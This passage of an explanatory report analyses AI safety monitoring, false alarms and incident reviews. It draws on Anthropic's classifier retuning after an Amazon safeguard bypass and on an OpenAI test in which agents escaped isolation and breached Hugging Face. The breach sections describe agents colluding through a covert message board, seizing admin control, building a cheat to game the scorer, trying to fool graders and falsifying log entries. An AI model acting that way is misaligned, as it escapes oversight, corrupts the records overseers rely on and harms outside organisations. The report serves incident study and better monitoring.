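On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

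Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown, the most expensive response in the earlier table, followed an alert about a nearly harmless bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, although it says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government also had to act before anyone had finished the comparison with other models, so the shutdown may have been reasonable at the time even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

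Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It accepted these extra false alarms even though, by its own account, the technique had exposed no dangerous ability unique to the model. The decision makes more sense once another suspension is counted among the consequences of a miss.

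The episode also shows that a perfect test score proves little about misses. At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had tried harmful single-message requests on Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none. A bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Amazon's technique was narrower than that and the tests had not covered it, so it does not contradict either result.

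### What the August retuning changed

On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts on which harmless uses to exempt, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5.

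The next version of the model, Fable 5.1, came out in September with a change to the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's figures from June to September are easy to confuse because almost every one has a different base.

| Announced | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June, launch | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback, justified or not |
| June, system card | About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the hidden safeguard |
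| June, redeployment | Over 99% | Uses of the Amazon technique that the new classifier blocks |
| August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| September | 85% less often | Alerts on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine |
| September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding product |

The 85% drop reported in August covers all biology fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the same drop only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If both are right, fallbacks on everything else, including professional virology, either also fell by about 85% or were too few to affect the total. The second explanation is more likely, because far more people ask about symptoms than about viral genetics. Because easy questions would then make up most of the total, it cannot show whether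 the classifier still catches dangerous ones.

Part of the 60% improvement in cybersecurity comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not, so some requests that once triggered an intervention no longer do. Users benefit as much as they would from a more accurate classifier. But estimating the classifier's quality requires separate figures for the rule change and the gain in accuracy, and Anthropic gives only the total.

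In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "false positive" for uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If the classifier stops a vaccine researcher's virology question, that is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to stop such questions whoever asks them. It is still a false alarm for the cost formula, which counts any alert on harmless behaviour. Anthropic's count of false positives will therefore be lower than the number of harmless requests its classifiers stop, and most of the uncounted requests will come from professional scientists and security workers.

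Anthropic published much less about misses than about false alarms. It said it had verified that the retrained biology classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research can serve good or bad ends), but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, it reported that neither its own tests nor outside ones had found a jailbreak of critical severity, which is not a miss rate either.

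The value of the change depends heavily on that number, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send a million biology requests, ten of them harmful, and the original classifier stopped 900,000 harmless ones. Cutting those by 85% spares users 765,000 false alarms. If the classifier still catches 99% of harmful requests, the change has no downside. If it catches only 95%, it misses 0.4 more harmful requests per million, and the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1.9 million times as bad as a false alarm. At the earlier invented price of $1 per fallback, the average loss from a missed request would have to be below about $1.9 million. A successful biological attack would cost far more, but very few missed requests would lead to one.

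A company guarding against weapons development has good reason not to publish exactly what its classifiers miss, since attackers would read it. It could give its overall miss rate to an outside evaluator, or publish a range, without revealing which requests get through. Neither figure would help much if the test requests were easier to recognise than a real attacker's.

False alarms also have a commercial cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This is one supplier's impression, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Still, it suggests a cost that alert logs would not show, because a customer who leaves stops generating alerts.

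The wide margin remains. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 launched with biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. As cheaper models become more capable, more users will encounter false alarms even if each classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic probably has the data to calculate a false-alarm rate. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. But it is also introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects their privacy, but it may also leave the verdicts on many alerts scattered across hundreds of companies, none of which can see the overall rate.

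### When the alarm itself does the harm

Most false alarms in public incident catalogues come from systems whose alerts lead to something much worse than a fallback, such as an arrest or a demand for money.

In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a weapon. Police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old at gunpoint. The school district's security staff had reviewed the image, identified the false alarm within minutes and cancelled the alert. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Either a more accurate detector or a rule against calling the police before a reviewer confirms the alert would have prevented this incident.

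In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS that accused people of benefit fraud. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it seized some people's wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong, a precision of about 7%. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

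MiDAS is unusual because the review produced a precision figure as well as accounts of individual cases. The 7% precision was disastrous in Michigan because each alert led directly to a penalty. It would be excellent for the monitor in the password example, where reviewing alerts could be worthwhile even though only 0.3% of them were real.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours after face-recognition software matched his old driving-licence photo to a blurred image of a shoplifter. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. The settlement is one of the few sums attached to a single false alarm from an AI system, but it also reflects the police's failure to check the match, and it might have been very different with another lawyer or court.

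Figures on wrongful account bans are rare. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost his email, photos and phone number. Discord's mistaken bans, described earlier, were false alarms of the same broad kind, but Discord restored the accounts. The father suffered far greater harm because his appeal failed.

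These cases reached the catalogues because they were extreme. Suppose a school system's detector raises 10,000 false alarms, each of which costs staff $50 to dismiss, and one also leads to a wrongful arrest and a $300,000 settlement. The average cost is $80 per false alarm. Treating the settlement as typical would overestimate that average by a factor of 3,750, while ignoring the arrest would underestimate it by $30. Calculating the average requires the operator's count of false alarms, because the same settlement would add $3,000 per alarm if there had been only 100.

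### Alarm fatigue

False alarms can also cause harm by leading people to ignore alarms. In the simulation described in the previous section, Turan assumed that reviewers become less reliable when they have too much to read. The best measurements of this effect come from hospitals, where monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range.

Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, with 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 89% were false.

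That study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to measure response times in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. Most of the alarms needed no action, including 99% of those on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have a different cause. For example, a nurse may be busier on a day with many alarms, or may have learned that a particular patient's sensor keeps slipping.

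Slow responses to alarms can kill patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them involved a death. The reports were voluntary, so they don't measure how often such events happen. Alarm fatigue was one cause, and others included alarms that someone had turned off or set wrongly.

A bedside alarm interrupts a nurse who is doing something else, and the nurse can often check it with a glance at the patient. An AI monitor's reviewer, by contrast, works through a queue and may need ten minutes to read one session. The hospital studies therefore support the general idea that repeated false alarms slow people down, but they give no basis for Turan's assumption that each extra review lowers reliability by two percentage points.

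Security operations centres, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks, are a closer match. Alerts there also arrive in a queue, and attackers also try to look innocent. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed and interviewed analysts about these alerts. The figure in the title reflects the analysts' perceptions and is not a measured rate. Many of the alerts they complained about were technically correct. The software had detected what its rule described, such as someone transferring a large file at night, but the person had a legitimate reason.

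AI monitors will produce many alerts of this kind. The biology classifier is working as designed when it flags a vaccine researcher, and OpenAI's monitor was working as designed when it flagged an agent that eventually obeyed the rules. Better detection does little to reduce such alerts, because the detections are already correct. It helps more to know the context, such as who the user is and what they are authorised to do. Anthropic's access programmes for verified scientists and security workers use this approach.

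Reviewers may also miss real attacks because they seldom see one, even when the workload is light. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that some of these errors were hasty responses that people would correct if given the chance, so the effect may be smaller for a reviewer who can reopen a case.

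In the password example, only 0.3% of alerts are real at the lower leak rate. If reviewers missed 30% of those, the cost per leak prevented would rise from about $15,900 to $22,700. Reading a transcript differs from scanning an image, so 30% is only a plausible value to try. An operator could measure its own miss rate by planting test cases among the alerts, and reviewers would then also see cases that look like real attacks more often. OpenAI's deliberate tests, which produced many of its 1,000 moderate alerts, may have had some of this effect.

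## Post-incident reviews

A post-incident review starts from one event and works back to whatever allowed it. Suppose the assistant in the password example leaks a password and the monitor raises no alert. The operator's review would have roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the logs, along with the model version, its instructions and the monitor's settings, because repairs often overwrite them.
2. Build a timeline of what the assistant did and what staff could see at each moment.
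3. Find the contributing causes. The assistant may have followed a hidden instruction, but it also had access to passwords it did not need.
4. Ask whether an alert fired. If one did, find out who read it, what they did and why.
5. Give each correction an owner and a deadline.
6. Check the corrections later, by trying to reproduce the failure and by counting similar events.

Counting similar events takes a long time to show whether a fix worked. If leaks happened twice a year on average before the fix, there would be about a 14% chance of a year without one even if nothing had been fixed.

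Many engineering teams make their reviews blameless. They assume that staff acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for whatever made a bad decision seem reasonable. They do this because people who expect punishment leave things out. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports for the same reason. Teams that hold blameless reviews still assign responsibility for the corrections.

Blameless reviews also help counter hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The alert that came before a disaster stands out in a timeline written afterwards, but on the day it was one of many. At the lower leak rate in the password example, only about one alert in 300 is real, so an analyst who dismissed the real one had probably dismissed hundreds of harmless ones correctly. A reviewer can test whether the alert stood out at the time by mixing it with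 harmless ones and showing them all to analysts who do not know the outcome. If most of them dismiss it too, replacing the first analyst will not help.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and a detailed technical report followed on 26 August.

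The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Most ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

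The technical report from OpenAI shows that staff had several chances to notice the problem before the breach.

| Date | What staff or monitors saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the shared service as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
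| 5 July | After the service crashed, an alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

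The alert on 27 June was correct, and responders worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board. The failures came afterwards, in the decision to let the run continue and in what staff passed on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or what it meant.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is accurate, but hindsight makes the June decision look easier than it was. ExploitGym tasks require agents to hack things, so a security tool may well flag suspicious activity during a normal run. Whether the on-call staff were careless depends partly on how many similar alerts had been harmless, and OpenAI does not give that number.

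OpenAI also does not give the staff's reasons. Its report names no individuals, as is usual in a blameless review, but such a review should explain the reasons for a bad decision. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The tool's alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced that intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its own role in the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

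OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, described in the previous section, was little help because OpenAI had focused that kind of monitoring on coding rather than research tests. The lack of top-severity alerts in tens of millions of coding sessions therefore gave no information about how agents behaved when taking the ExploitGym test.

OpenAI identifies several contributing causes besides the flaws in the shared service. One is that many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training also contributed. OpenAI found in its training records that the model had earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and that it probed its surroundings more often as training went on.

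### Two investigations of one breach

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune (2026), the joint report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

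| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026 | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Access | Its own systems, records and staff | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed and what to change | Seven agreed questions, mainly about the agents' actions and reasoning |
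| Left out | Why staff responded as they did | Safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's response and planned changes |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The joint investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because the results would help other agents on the board.

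More data changed the investigators' understanding. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected because the agent had used the message board. METR had thought a recurring label on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

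Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case played down a plainly malicious act. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule that out.

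The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000. METR says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgements in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

The largest gap for monitoring is that METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI handled its alerts. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but does not say whether those included the alert history. The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened on 27 June. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, can choose their questions without an airline's permission.

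### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) drew a similar explanation from Hugging Face's own review. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

METR's explanation has better support. Hugging Face could see what the agents did in its systems, while METR could also read their reasoning. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary on Redwood's website, the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours, which let them produce the code that proved success on any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the code properly, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never turned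 that check on.

The agents' motive affects which correction to choose. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better, but that would achieve little if the agents already had a universal cheat. Removing the impossible tasks makes sense in either case.

The other disagreement is about the logs. OpenAI says none of the agents' observed attempts to falsify their recorded actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified actions in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%, though all were small and obvious tests. In one, the transcript showed a different word from the one the agent's command should have printed. The two statements may refer to different records or periods, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the disagreement.

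Even a few falsified entries are a serious problem for a reviewer, because every later step of the review depends on the logs. An operator can reduce the risk by recording an agent's actions on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little or no sign of wanting to deceive people, though a future agent might have a different target.

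### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reduced its research systems' internet access, put high-risk agents in more isolated environments, and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It is also building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once and deciding in advance who may order a pause.

The change most relevant to false alarms is a new rule for the most severe alerts. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The rule requires someone to show that continuing is safe, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.

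The timeline of 19 July suggests how much this could help. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as access keys. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so a pause under the new rule would have come at about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets.

The rule also makes some false alarms more expensive, because any that staff cannot clear in half an hour will stop people's work. The rule may still be worthwhile. If a pause costs $10,000 and a breach costs $10 million, a pause is justified under the threshold formula whenever the chance of a breach is above about 0.1%.

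OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the test is easy to pass because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. OpenAI also reports that an automated reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts the company tried. It gives no false-alarm rate for either system. A harder test would use incidents that did not influence the design, mixed with thousands of ordinary runs.

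An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. They had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

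The models were supposed to attack invented targets, but a mistake in the test set-up gave them access to the internet. As at OpenAI, they were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
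|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | They exploited flaws in a shared service | The test set-up left the internet within reach |
| Who first noticed an intrusion | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old transcripts |
| From first intrusion to telling the victim | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six affected runs across the three incidents. Catalogues lack this kind of denominator. The three incidents amount to about two per 100,000 such runs, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 6. The true rate would be higher if the search missed any incidents.

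The same figures show how small the share of incidents that get reported can be. A catalogue built from news could not have contained any of the three incidents until Anthropic looked. The victims of at least two could not have reported them either, because they did not know about them.

### Finding similar cases and filing the result

A reviewer can use a catalogue to check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. In the AI Incident Database, the obvious first step is to search by type of system, type of harm and distinctive phrases. The October 2026 version of the guide by Atherton and McGregor adds a tag for AI agent systems, but editors do not have to add it to older records. A reviewer who searches by tag alone will therefore miss some older incidents involving agents.

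Incidents with similar headlines may have different causes. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, while in Anthropic's tests the barrier was missing. However, both companies ran hacking tests with their usual safeguards off. The database's "variant" label would not link the two cases because it requires the same AI system, so a reviewer looking for a recurrent cause has to compare the details of cases involving different systems.

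Finding the same condition in many incidents also does not show that it causes them. Suppose monitoring was off in all ten incidents a reviewer finds. If companies turn monitoring off in nearly every hacking test, the reviewer would see this pattern even if monitoring made no difference. The reviewer needs to know how often tests with and without monitoring end safely. Catalogues omit safe tests, but a company's own logs include them, so Anthropic's 141,006 runs are more useful here than another dozen news stories. Lowenstein Sandler warns that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

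The reviewer can submit the finished review to the database, and editors can attach it to the existing incident as a report or a response. A large event may have more than one record, since the new version of the guide allows one for the whole campaign and others for its parts. The Hugging Face breach could be split this way, because the agents also broke into an application that a customer ran on another company's cloud service. Security lessons can go to MITRE, which publishes Rapid Response Reports such as the one on OpenClaw. A legal deadline may require a first notice long before the review is complete.

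A catalogue entry keeps very little of a full review. For example, the AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) correctly reports that misconfigured tests let Claude models into three organisations' systems between April and July, and that Anthropic temporarily halted training and tightened security. It leaves out the 141,006 runs, the missing safeguards and the fact that two victims had noticed nothing. The entry is dated 1 September, so anyone counting incidents by entry date would record spring intrusions as autumn ones.

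The AI Incident Database's short descriptions would have the same problem with the Hugging Face breach. Its rules would also exclude much of the story. The notes that agents left for one another in May would not count as an incident, because they were written during training and had harmed nobody. A reader of the catalogue would learn that agents broke into a company in July, but probably not that staff had seen an alert in June.

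### How rarely companies explain

Detailed reviews like OpenAI's are unusual. In early 2023 the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from the companies that built or used the systems involved, in the hope of learning technical details that news stories omit. *From Incidents to Insights* examined the results in March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The researchers read them and found that 97% did not fit the database's definition, which required a public official response from a company or person allegedly responsible. Some recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians. In others, a company had only answered a journalist, often by blaming someone else. For example, after a hospital tool for predicting sepsis performed much worse than advertised, the developer's spokesperson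 said that customers could adjust it.

Only five of the 163 reports were official responses. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. None of the five contained enough technical detail for another developer to learn from. (One passage in the paper gives the total number of reports as 64, but only 163 fits the 97% figure.)

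The researchers also suggest that companies respond less often when they both build and run the system. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of the 48 with responses, a gap that chance could easily explain with so few incidents. Their comparison of how Microsoft treated different victims has even less evidence behind it, with only one case of each kind. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users and opened an investigation after another incident harmed an organisation.

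These figures describe what the database held, and companies may have carried out thorough reviews in private. The database has since broadened its definition of a response. Under the October 2026 guide, a response is any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a lawsuit or a new regulation. More of the 163 reports might qualify today, so a future rise in responses would not necessarily mean companies had become more open.

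*From Incidents to Insights* cites a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The study identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. It could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their reports, which does not happen for most AI incidents.

### Do reviews prevent repetition?

No published study appears to have measured whether reviewing AI incidents makes them less likely to recur. Aviation's safety record has improved, but it cannot be used to isolate the effect of either reviews or shared records.

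A review that looks only at what broke can prevent an exact repetition without preventing the next incident. The events at OpenAI are a small, discouraging example. After the alert of 5 July, staff diagnosed the problem and closed the routes they had found within about a day. Three early attempts by agents to regain internet access failed, but on 8 July, hours after testing resumed, agents got out through a different flaw. The repair seems to have worked on the known routes, but agents were still given impossible tasks and still tended to look for a way out.

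Anthropic found three intrusions within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, after missing the earliest for months. This more encouraging case shows that one company's disclosure can help another discover its own incidents, though it does not show that publishing reviews prevents them.

### Why reviews lead to more alerts

Reviews usually begin with an incident that monitoring missed, so reviewers naturally ask what alert would have caught it. They can nearly always find one because they know exactly what to look for. The new alert's false alarms occur in ordinary sessions, which the reviewers never examine.

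Suppose the operator in the password example holds five reviews, each of which adds a rule that flags another 0.02% of harmless sessions. Each rule looks inexpensive on its own, but together they double the false alarms from 1,000 to 2,000 per million sessions. If they also raise the share of leaks caught from 90% to 95%, and there are 3.5 leaks per million sessions, each additional leak caught costs about $286,000 in reviewers' time. The average across all leaks caught is about $30,000, so an operator who looks only at the average could miss how little the new rules achieve.

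Extra alerts are sometimes worth having, as Anthropic judged when it blocked Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, but a company should know how many false alarms it is accepting. Before adding a rule, the company can run it on a month of past sessions and count the alerts. It can also set a date to remove the rule unless, by then, the rule has caught something or still passes a test with planted cases.

The better remedy is to review false alarms the same way as misses. Each month the operator could take a random sample, plus the few that did the most damage, and ask why each alert fired, what its consequences were and what information would have cleared it sooner. A school that reviewed only missed weapons would not uncover the communication failure behind the search at Kenwood High School.

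Reviewing false alarms can also help prevent misses. OpenAI's on-call staff had a correct alert two weeks before the breach. OpenAI could count how often earlier hacking tests had produced harmless alerts that looked the same. If there were many, cutting them might have done more to make the correct one stand out than adding another detector.
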